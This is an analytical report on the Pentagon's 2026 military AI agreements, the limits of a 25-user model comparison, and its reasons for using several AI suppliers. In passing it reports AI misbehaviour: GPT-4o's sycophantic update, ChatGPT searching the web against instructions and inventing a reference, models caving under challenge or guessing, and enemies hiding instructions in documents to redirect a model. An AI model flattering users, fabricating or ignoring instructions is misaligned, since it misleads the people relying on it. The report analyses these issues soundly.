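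OpenAI emphasizes its technical arrangements more than the wording. It supplies the models only through the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards around a model, including programs called classifiers that monitor how people use it. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also work alongside the users. An amendment dated 27 February, among the papers The Intercept obtained, confirms this by allowing the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and their theatre components.

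### Google's agreement

Google was slower and was still discussing classified use with the Pentagon on 16 April, six weeks into the trial, according to press reports collected in OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). On 27 April the Pentagon announced that it was adding two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, to its AI portal (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026). News of the agreement on classified use came a day later.

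Google's part in the trial is unclear because it had no classified agreement in March. Gemini may have been used only for unclassified work at first, or it may have joined later than OpenAI's model. Alternatively, the July 2025 prototype agreement may have covered a limited test on classified material. Bloomberg's article does not settle this because it described which models users were examining in May, not which they had in the first week.

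Google has not published any of its terms. The best account of them is Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, based on one person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, Google confirmed the deal's existence a day after more than 580 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such an arrangement.

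The agreement reportedly allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, which covers choosing targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that the system is not meant for such uses. But Google gets no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

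This wording is weaker than OpenAI's published language in some ways. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses a wish rather than the duty that "shall not" creates. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance with a person in charge would be acceptable. The reference to target selection goes further than anything in OpenAI's extracts, but it also follows "should not".

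The larger difference is over safeguards. OpenAI says it controls its own, while Google reportedly agreed to change its safeguards on request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It called access to its commercial models on standard industry terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

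### The agreements of 1 May

On the morning of 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Later that day its technology office added Oracle, which published its own notice (Oracle, 2026). The announcement on the War Department website now names all eight companies, but early articles that give the number as seven describe the first version.

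Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply proprietary models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide cloud services. Reflection is a startup backed by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Michael said the group included suppliers of open-source models and that the Pentagon wanted "diversity of supply".

The Pentagon's announcement said the companies "will provide resources" for Levels 6 and 7, which did not mean that soldiers could use all these companies' AI on classified networks that day. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or disclose any payments. DefenseScoop asked for more information but could not establish whether all eight companies had full authorisation.

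OpenAI was further along than most, with models already deployed by 17 March, according to Michael. That day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic tools used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). These statements can both be true if OpenAI's models were running on a classified network but could not yet replace Claude in that work. By then or soon after, Amazon was offering OpenAI's models to US agencies for classified and unclassified work, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

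| | OpenAI, early March | OpenAI, 21 May | Google, early March | Google, 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for classified work | Agreed 27 February | In place | Under discussion | Agreed by 28 April |
| Security approval for classified use | Not disclosed | Deployed, according to Michael; levels not disclosed | None known | Levels 6 and 7 planned; completion not confirmed |
| Hosting | Cloud only | Amazon's cloud, possibly others | Known only for unclassified use | Partly Google's own infrastructure |
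| Connection to Maven | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Whether the limits bind the military

OpenAI argues that its contract is stricter than it looks because it refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". On this reading, if the Pentagon loosened its directive on autonomous weapons next year, OpenAI's models would still have to meet the 2023 version. The published text cites that directive by date. Tillipman thought this gave OpenAI's reading limited support, because the effect depends on unpublished language about how the contract incorporates those rules. Astral Codex Ten was more sceptical, noting that the opening permission for "all lawful purposes" is undated and that contracts normally follow the law as it changes.

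Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argued that because OpenAI defined its limits through existing law, it left the Pentagon to interpret them. OpenAI's main remedies apply only after the Pentagon has acted. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects usually has to keep working and seek money later. The law that provides this procedure does not cover "other transaction" agreements, so if OpenAI signed one, it has only the remedies it negotiated.

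OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but by then the military would already have used the model in a way the company objected to. Termination also might not stop the military from using a model in wartime. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

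Repeating the law in a contract has some value. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional right to privacy, but it could complain that the government had broken its contract with the company.

Critics also objected to particular words. The ban on "intentional" surveillance may not cover information about Americans that the military picks up while watching foreigners, which officials call incidental collection. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count using a model to compile dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance". He also told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract really excluded the NSA (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026). Carson has an interest in the matter because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national-security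 lawyer at the Justice Department, said OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract.

The technical safeguards are a better argument for OpenAI, because a classifier can block a request before any harm occurs. The contract's cloud-only rule is less convincing. OpenAI says the rule means its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. Astral Codex Ten replied that an AI in a data centre could steer a drone over a communications link, as a human pilot does. An enemy could jam the link, which makes this design less attractive, but the rule does not prevent it.

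Control of the safety stack matters more. OpenAI would have much the same power that Hegseth refused to leave with Anthropic if it could block lawful requests that cross its red lines, but the blocks would offer little protection if the Pentagon could overrule them. In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models without supplier rules that "may limit lawful military applications", which suggests that the Pentagon can overrule the blocks. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would persuade the government to tolerate the safety stack "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

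OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight" that might have settled the question, but the government redacted all of its text. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had received on Google and xAI. That is weak evidence of a real difference, because the outlet was still waiting for those companies' equivalent documents covering classified networks.

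The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract update, numbered P00003, that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national-security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February recorded OpenAI's agreement to an update with that number. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates", and that the Pentagon had removed it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew that statement within hours, and days later said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

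OpenAI's account may well be correct, but neither side had released the final P00003 to support it. The 27 February update keeps the same heading on testing and refining "Mission Models", and the text beneath it is again redacted. Even if the phrase was only draft wording, it shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses and asked OpenAI for one weeks before it banned Claude.

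## What a comparison by 25 users can and cannot show

Twenty-five experienced users can find a model's common faults and notice when almost all of them prefer the same model, but they are too few to rank two models of similar quality or to measure rare errors. Because the Pentagon released no scores, outsiders can only work out the most that such a trial could have established and what might have distorted it. For example, the wording of the prompts alone could have decided the result.

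### How prompts can reverse a ranking

Suppose an office has a model summarise 100 reports, and the staff count the summaries they can use without rewriting. They have spent a year refining a prompt for Model A. They try that prompt on Model B too, and then a colleague who knows Model B well writes a different one. The numbers here are made up.

| | Prompt written for Model A | Prompt written for Model B |
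|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 usable summaries | 70 usable summaries |
| Model B | 72 usable summaries | 84 usable summaries |

With the old prompt, Model A scores 80 and Model B scores 72. When each model gets the prompt written for it, Model B leads by 84 to 80. Giving both models the same prompt favours the model the staff wrote it for, even though it seems fairer.

When users adapt prompts to each model, the results depend partly on their skill at prompting it. A user with a year's practice on Model A and a week's on Model B might get only 78 usable summaries from Model B and report that Model A is better. A colleague who is better at prompting Model B might get 84 and report the opposite. The Pentagon's official said that varying the prompts had helped get the best out of the models, but did not say who rewrote them or how much time each model got.

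Real models do change rank like this. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles, first with a one-sentence instruction and then with prompts that software had tuned for each model. With the plain instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% of the puzzles, behind GPT-5.6 Luna at 31.7% and Muse Spark at 31.9%. Its best tuned prompts raised it to 33.9%, ahead of both. Tuning did not improve Luna's score and raised Muse Spark's by less than a percentage point. When they gave Flash Lite's best prompt to the other seven models, five did worse.

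*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) found similar reshuffling on business tasks, which are closer to staff work than chess puzzles are, such as answering questions about product manuals and extracting data from delivery notes. The researchers ranked five models on eight sets of tasks, before and after tuning the prompt for each model. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.23. But the ranking hardly changed on a simple task of sorting users' requests into three categories. The models dated from 2024. The researchers tuned each prompt only once, so some of the reshuffling may be due to chance.

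Other results suggest that the problem is often smaller. In an experiment reported in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers tried prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the other ten. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, and the models gave the same answers as before about 90% of the time.

A closer parallel to the Pentagon's problem comes from Verint, a company whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million customer-service chats a month. It had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that was about to be retired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to improve Verint's Claude prompt for one candidate replacement, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite: by hand, with an Amazon tool and with an automatic optimiser. None of the new prompts was clearly better than the original. The test sets were small, so a modest improvement could have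 gone undetected, but the result suggests that a Pentagon office with hundreds of Claude prompts may find that many of them work well enough unchanged.

The prompts probably matter most when the candidates perform similarly and when a model has to work with other software. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked models questions that a small program could answer if the model chose to run it. One model, Qwen3-8B, had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule. Under four wordings of the question, it used the program and answered correctly each time. Under a fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the program's answer in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

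The researchers measured how far the accuracy gap between two models moved as the wording changed. On the chemistry questions, it typically moved by 17 percentage points when the models had to run the program themselves, and by 2 points when they received its answer. These were open models, much smaller than the Pentagon's candidates, and the effect became undetectable in the models that the researchers tested with a different description of the tools. The result is still a reason for caution about a trial on a platform separate from Maven, because a model that does well when a user pastes in a report may do less well when it has to decide which database to search.

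Users also need time to learn a new model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator, with at least ten attempts each. People given OpenAI's DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than those given its predecessor, DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts as they saw what the new model could do.

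The split may be quite different for text models in 2026. But if it is at all similar, users who judge a replacement in their first days with it, using habits they learned on Claude, will underrate it. Having software rewrite the prompts may not help, since automatic rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage in the same experiment.

### How much 25 votes can prove

Suppose, as an illustration, that 15 of the 25 users prefer Model B to Model A. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar users who would prefer Model B is about 41% to 77%. If many groups of 25 took the same test, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. Because this interval extends below 50%, it is still plausible that most similar users would prefer Model A.

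This is the Wilson interval, and the formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.6), n is the number of users (25) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend it for small tests because the usual textbook formula tends to make results look more certain than they are. The textbook formula breaks down completely when everyone agrees. If all 25 users chose Model B, it would give an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, as if no other user could ever disagree. The Wilson interval would run from 87% to 100%.

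Another way to judge the result is a sign test, which calculates how often 25 people with no real preference would split this unevenly by chance, as if each had tossed a coin. They would split 15 to 10 or wider, in either direction, 42% of the time, and 17 to 8 or wider 11% of the time. Researchers commonly require a figure below 5%. A model would need at least 18 of the 25 votes to meet that threshold, since a split of 18 to 7 or wider happens 4.3% of the time.

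Requiring 18 votes protects against false winners, but it also means that the trial would miss many real ones.

| True share of users who prefer Model B | Chance that at least 18 of 25 choose it | Users needed for an 80% chance of detecting the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | about 200 |
| 70% | 51% | about 50 |
| 80% | 89% | about 20 |

Even if 70% of all such users prefer one model, that model would get the 18 votes needed to show it in only about half of trials this size. A result short of 18 votes would not mean that the two models are equally good, because the Pentagon may have asked too few people to detect a difference.

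The trial was also much too small to show by voting whether different models suit different situations, as the official suggested they might. If the 25 users were spread evenly, each of the five commands had five. Even a unanimous vote within a command would give a sign-test p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% limit. Comparing more models also makes a false winner more likely. With three models, there are three pairs to compare, and the chance of at least one false winner can be as high as 13%.

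Treating every vote as independent would make the trial look bigger than it was. If each of the 25 users compared the models on 40 prompts, the trial would produce 1,000 votes. But one user's votes tend to be similar because they reflect the same tastes and the same sort of work. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 votes would carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, even textbook formulas that allow for this clustering gave confidence intervals that were too narrow.

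The result also depends on which tasks the users tested. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, differ sharply by category, particularly for mathematics and data processing. If most of the 25 users tested summarising, their overall favourite would mainly show which model they preferred for that task.

### Who voted and what they knew

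Heavy users are a sensible choice for the trial because they know what they need and notice when an answer is poor. But they are not typical of the people who will eventually use the chosen model. Less experienced users might do better with a model that handles vague prompts well, even if experts find it dull. Experience can also make people harder to please. In the Army War College's exercise, the examiners who frequently used AI rated the models below average, while one who used it occasionally was pleasantly surprised. With only eight examiners, this difference could easily be chance.

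Attachment to Claude may also have distorted the comparison. Many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI moved them from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in 2025. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that an anonymous developer then built, which showed pairs of answers without naming the models so people could find out which they actually preferred. Some of the 25 users expected to prefer Claude and may have rated its rivals lower out of loyalty. Others may have rated the rivals higher because Hegseth had already announced that Claude would be removed, and they had little to gain by praising a banned product.

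Hiding the models' names would reduce both effects. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between literary passages by a human and by an AI. They picked the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. Among 25 users, a shift of that size would change three or four votes, enough to turn an inconclusive 15 to 10 into an apparently significant result.

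Blind testing is practical. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, had 490 people hold 850 conversations comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5. It called the models "Model A" and "Model B" and reshuffled the names for every conversation. Even partial blinding is better than none, though experienced users may still recognise a model by its style. Claude's long answers in the War College examinations, for example, would have been hard to mistake for ChatGPT's.

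The order in which people try the models also matters. A user who tests OpenAI's model in the morning and Google's in the afternoon knows the task better by the second test, which helps Google's model, but is also more tired, which may hurt it. If everyone uses the same order, no analysis can separate these effects from the quality of the models.

Finally, a model can change during the trial while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. The trial ran for at least eleven weeks, and newer Gemini models reached the Pentagon's unclassified portal during that time. If the trial platform also received new versions, users in March and May were voting on different versions, and their combined votes would not measure any one of them.

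### A better trial with the same 25 people

The Pentagon could have dealt with most of these problems without recruiting more users. Each of the 25 could have brought four real tasks from their own work, with the source documents and a note on what a correct answer must contain. That would have produced 100 tasks, in roughly the proportions the commands need.

The trial would compare three models, one of which should be Claude. Verint used its existing model as the standard for acceptable quality, and the Pentagon could do the same with Claude while it still had access. The organisers would then choose one version of each model and use it for the whole trial.

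For each model, someone who knows it well would get the same number of hours to adapt the prompts, using practice tasks that do not appear in the trial. The organisers would also run the old Claude prompts unchanged on the two rivals. Results from the unchanged prompts would show how much quality the military would lose on the first day after a switch, and results from the adapted ones would show how much of that loss staff could recover by adapting the prompts.

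Each task would go to two users, and each user would judge three unlabelled answers to each of eight tasks. At ten minutes an answer, the 24 answers would take each user about four hours. Three models can appear in six orders, so 24 users could cover each order four times, with one user left over.

The judges would also need clear instructions about what counts as good. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared the safety rankings of six models under 12 versions of the instructions to an automated judge. The safest and least safe models kept their places almost every time, while models in the middle often swapped. Human judges are not software, but if one user rewards brevity and another rewards completeness, their ratings measure different things.

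The organisers could collect separate scores for errors of fact, missing information, refusals, time saved and preference, rather than ask for an overall favourite. They should decide in advance how to combine the scores. Casey and colleagues eliminated models in stages. They first removed two OpenAI models that could not keep to the required format, then any model that they could not confidently call more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, then one that was too slow. They then considered style and price, and chose two models for different jobs, which is the sort of outcome the Pentagon's official had in mind.

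Scoring tasks also gives the organisers more data than a single vote per user. Suppose that on 30 of the 100 tasks, one model answers correctly and the other doesn't, and that the same model is right on 21 of those 30. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only 4.3% of the time. This would be decent evidence that one model is better at tasks like these, although 25 people would still be a small sample of users.

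Judging finished answers doesn't show how a model behaves in a longer conversation, so each user should also spend a few days working freely with each model. The users would note faults rather than give a score.

### What a small group of experts does well

A small trial can be good for finding faults even when it can't reliably rank the models. If a fault would affect one user in ten, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 users will run into it. One clear report can be enough to act on, even if no other user reports the same fault.

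A count of users' preferences can miss a problem that experienced testers notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The automated tests had looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but a few of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release and concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

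MilBench, the Army War College's pilot examination of four commercial models, is the best public example in a military setting. The college's students answer three questions from a list of 12, and the faculty then question them on each answer for ten minutes. Boyce and colleagues report that in the pilot, three panels asked every model two or three questions from the same list. Sessions lasted from about 15 minutes to an hour, and the models received no course materials. The examiners graded separately before agreeing on a result, and gave equal weight to three categories, one of which was strategic thinking.

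| Model | Average grade (maximum 4.33) | Range of category grades | Faults the examiners noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | 3.33–4.33 | Gave way at once when challenged on a planning error |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 2.67–3.67 | Described an outdated procurement process as current; invented a reference to the curriculum; searched the internet despite instructions not to |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 3.00–3.67 | Fell into clipped fragments after about 20 minutes; flippant tone |
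| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.00–3.67 | Confused an Army concept with the joint one; voice and answers deteriorated after 10 to 15 minutes |

Claude averages an A, and the other three models average a B-plus, with scores too close to rank. Boyce and colleagues reported that every model passed every examination. However, ChatGPT's lowest category grade is a B-minus, and students need at least a B in all three categories to pass, so the session with that grade looks like a fail under the students' rule.

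The faults are more useful than the grades. A standard test of separate questions would not have shown that Gemini got worse as the conversation went on, which examiners on several panels compared to a student getting tired. It also would not have shown how the models handled the names of American adversaries. Gemini described Chinese activities in detail but avoided the word "China" until an examiner pressed it, and ChatGPT kept to historical examples until someone told it to use current ones. That is a serious defect for a headquarters that plans against a particular country, and it took people who knew the subject to find it.

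The examiners also found that none of the four models reliably held to a correct answer when challenged. When an examiner challenged Claude's planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." Claude was right to concede that time, but a staff officer who is mistaken needs an assistant that won't give in. If the Pentagon's users pushed back on answers as they worked, they could have learned the same about their candidates within a day.

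MilBench's statistics count every category grade separately, which makes its ranking look much stronger than it is. Even the number of grades is uncertain, because the published sample sizes add up to 57 but the total in the notes is 58. Counting the panels is safer. If the four models were equally good, the chance that three independent panels would all put the same one first would be 6.25%, the same as for five unanimous users. Claude's lead was large, at about 0.6 of a grade point, and all three panels agreed on it, so it was probably real for this kind of examination.

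The examiners were not very consistent, though. One panel gave Gemini an A-minus, another a B-plus and the third a lower grade. One examiner graded all the models in the A range, then predicted below-average to failing grades in a survey. Since the panels were not blinded, Boyce and colleagues recommend that future ones grade anonymous transcripts. Transcripts would remove the voices and interruptions, but not the difference in length. Claude's long, orderly answers impressed most of the faculty, but one examiner would have preferred an opinion and a defence of it to encyclopedic knowledge. Users in a busy operations centre might also prefer a 30-second answer to a ten-minute one.

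If the same pattern held for operational work, replacing Claude would have given the military somewhat worse results, and the choice between OpenAI and Google would have mattered much less than the decision to leave Anthropic. An oral examination on strategy is weak evidence about operational work, especially since the models involved date from the beginning of the year.

### What a preference leaves out

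A user can easily prefer a summary that is wrong, because it may read well and save half an hour. The mistake only shows if someone checks the source. Automatic checks also miss mistakes. Casey and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human judgments, and the best grader still accepted roughly 38% of the wrong answers on Verint's own test questions. That figure is based on a small number of wrong answers, but it is a good reason to have people check a sample by hand.

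Refusals are also hard to judge by preference. A model may decline because its maker trained it to avoid a subject, which was the D.C. Circuit's concern, or because the documents do not contain the answer. Users may dislike both kinds of refusal, but the second is often the best response available. Verint counted "I don't know" separately because it prefers no answer to a confident mistake. A simple vote would not have shown that, with one of the automatically tuned prompts, Nova 2 Lite gave more correct answers on Verint's own questions but also declined to answer 7.5% of them, up from 2.1%. On a public set of questions, the same prompt increased refusals without improving accuracy.

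Some of the most serious errors are too rare for 25 people to see. If the users check 1,000 answers in total and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. A system that produces 10,000 answers a day could then make up to 30 dangerous mistakes daily. Finding such errors takes much larger automated tests, or specialists who look for the cases most likely to cause them.

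Specialists also need to assess security. A helpful answer doesn't show whether an enemy could redirect the model by hiding instructions in a captured document, or whether the platform exposes what users type. A high score from the users can't replace the security approval that classified networks require.

The people most at risk from a military model have no say in the comparison. According to the Bloomberg report in The Star, several human rights groups have warned that AI is unpredictable and that its speed and scale make this unpredictability more dangerous in war. They question whether anyone can use it in a way that limits harm to civilians, the wounded and people who surrender. An operator who compares two models will notice which one is quicker, but it may not become clear until long after the trial, if ever, whether that model also confuses a clinic with a command post.

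The official's remarks in the same report only partly answer this. The official said every conflict from now on will become more AI-enabled, and there is no reason to doubt the Pentagon's stated wish to avoid wrong targeting decisions. But the groups' point about scale holds even if the models improve. If a new model halves the share of mistaken targets but lets staff process ten times as many targets, the number of mistakes rises fivefold. Comparing models cannot settle how many targets commanders should approve in a day or how long a person should spend checking each one.

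A trial could at least measure part of the risk by testing the models on past cases in which investigators have established what a building was, including schools and hospitals, and counting how often each model missed the signs of what it was. The official described no such test and would not discuss the strike on the Iranian school. Until the investigation's findings are public, outsiders cannot know whether a replacement for Claude should be tested on that strike.

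## Why the Pentagon wants several AI systems instead of one

Pentagon officials have given four main reasons for wanting several AI models: a supplier might refuse a task or cut off its model in a crisis, no company should hold a favoured position, different models may suit different tasks, and a company that leads today may soon fall behind. Together these reasons make a good case against relying on one model, and would do so even if the Pentagon had never quarrelled with Anthropic. Whether the Pentagon had to exclude Anthropic is a separate question, though officials often treat the two questions as one.

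The underlying problem is vendor lock-in, which means depending on one supplier in a way that is costly or slow to end. Emil Michael described how it came about in *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic*, an All-In podcast episode of 6 March 2026. Anthropic had sent engineers to work alongside users at the military's regional commands and several intelligence agencies, which made Claude "very sticky" in their daily work. Other AI companies had put less effort into serving the government. Michael said that by the time the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, he had to "unentangle" it.

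A week later, in The a16z Show's *Emil Michael* (2026), he called this situation "vendor locked", said the Pentagon would never be "single threaded" again, and blamed the previous administration. The blame is only partly fair, because although Claude entered government use under President Biden, the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov and signed its own agreement with Anthropic in 2025, under President Trump. By mid-July that year, Albon reported, it also had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The four agreements did little to reduce the dependence while only one of the companies had a model on classified networks.

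### Losing a supplier in a crisis

Michael's main argument in March was that a supplier might fail the military in the middle of an operation. After US forces raided Venezuela in January and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but Michael took it as a warning, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). He wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a task during the next raid, and raised this with Hegseth. He said Pentagon leaders then realised they had no alternative to Claude.

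Michael said the contracts he had been reading contained dozens of restrictions, including limits on moving a satellite and on planning an operation that might lead to a strike. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. But Michael told The a16z Show that a model could "in theory" stop in the middle of an operation if its maker had designed it to switch off when users broke the terms.

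A refusal is more plausible than a shutdown. According to court evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could neither change the model nor switch it off after delivery, although Michael said on All-In that Anthropic controlled the hosted model and could change it. Models do sometimes refuse requests, and a second model is a good remedy because the user can immediately send it the same request, provided it is already running on the same network.

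The military has lost an AI supplier before. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, the programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the work, and Google is now among the companies that the Pentagon wants as alternatives to Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to continue with two limits, but the Pentagon ended the relationship. A backup would have been useful in both cases, because it protects the military when a supplier leaves and makes it easier for the Pentagon to dismiss one.

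A second supplier can reduce the military's risk of being left without a model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each supplier has a 10% chance of dropping out in a given year. A military with one supplier has a 10% chance of losing its only model. If it has two suppliers, and their troubles are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

But two AI companies may drop out for the same reason. Suppose that 4 of each supplier's 10 percentage points come from a shared cause that removes both at once. In the 96% of years without that shared event, each supplier then has a 6.25% chance of dropping out by itself, which brings its total back to 10% (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10). The chance of losing both is

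0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.044, or about 4.4%.

| Number of suppliers | Chance of losing all, no shared cause | Chance of losing all, with the shared cause | Chance of losing at least one, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 21% |

The second supplier still cuts the risk by more than half, but a third hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. More suppliers also mean more disruptions, although each disruption does less damage. The figures assume that the backup can take over at once. If engineers need six months to connect it, the military has no model during that time.

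Michael himself named a possible shared cause when he told All-In that all the leading AI companies except Elon Musk's had the same San Francisco "vibe", so any of them might get "wobbly" over policy. On The a16z Show he described four companies trading about a thousand researchers among themselves. There is evidence for this worry. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic's position in their open letter, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Ma reported. If researchers at several companies object to the same military project, their employers could come under pressure at the same time.

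The Pentagon may itself be adding to the risk of losing several companies at once. Michael said he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms", which is simpler and looks fair. But if one company cannot accept a clause, others may leave over it too.

He thought that the Pentagon might need only two or three suppliers in the long run, either as equals or as a main model with a backup. The arithmetic supports a small number if the companies differ in ways that affect the risk. A backup with different staff, a different cloud and a different attitude to military work would reduce that risk more than two extra suppliers that resemble the first.

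### Keeping any company from a favoured position

In May, the senior official who described the trial to Bloomberg said that the Pentagon wanted operators to have access to several models, so that no single company was favoured. The Pentagon had made a similar commitment on 1 May, when it announced the agreements for classified networks in a statement on the War Department website and promised "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock" and "a diverse suite of AI capabilities".

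The Pentagon did not explain what this architecture would be. In software, the phrase usually means a common layer between the models and the programs that use them, so that engineers can swap one model for another without rebuilding everything else. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the Pentagon planned to use the new tools. The eight agreements give the Pentagon more companies to choose from, but they do not make the models easy to swap.

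Competition should at least help with prices. Michael said in March that he would "love to be indifferent" between equally good models, because he could then make suppliers "compete on price". Threatening to leave a sole supplier is not very convincing when leaving takes six months. He told All-In that cost was not yet a problem for the Pentagon but would become one "for sure" as staff found harder jobs for AI. One of the hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, had just said that AI costs at his small software company had more than tripled since November 2025. Michael expected Google to have an advantage on cost because it owns its cloud and does not have to pay another company's margin.

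So far the Pentagon has not treated suppliers very evenly. Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. By 1 May, more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, according to the War Department statement, and many of them probably formed their habits on Google's model. Delays probably explain Gemini's exclusive period better than favouritism does, since officials had announced in February that the portal would offer ChatGPT.

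Equal treatment can also discourage effort. Anthropic became hard to replace partly because it went through security vetting and sent engineers to classified sites earlier than its rivals. A company that expects an equal share of the work whatever it does has less reason to make that effort. The Pentagon could reward the best performer with more work, but if it kept doing so, it would end up with a favoured company again.

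### Different models for different tasks

The senior official also said the Pentagon might find that particular models worked better in particular situations. Public tests support this, at least for commercial models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes a measure of how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed in 11% of such cases. Artificial Analysis reported in its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% at its highest effort setting.

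The 59% covers only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly. Of every 100 such questions, it gave a wrong answer to 59 and a partial answer or none to the other 41. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11 of every 100 questions it failed to answer correctly.

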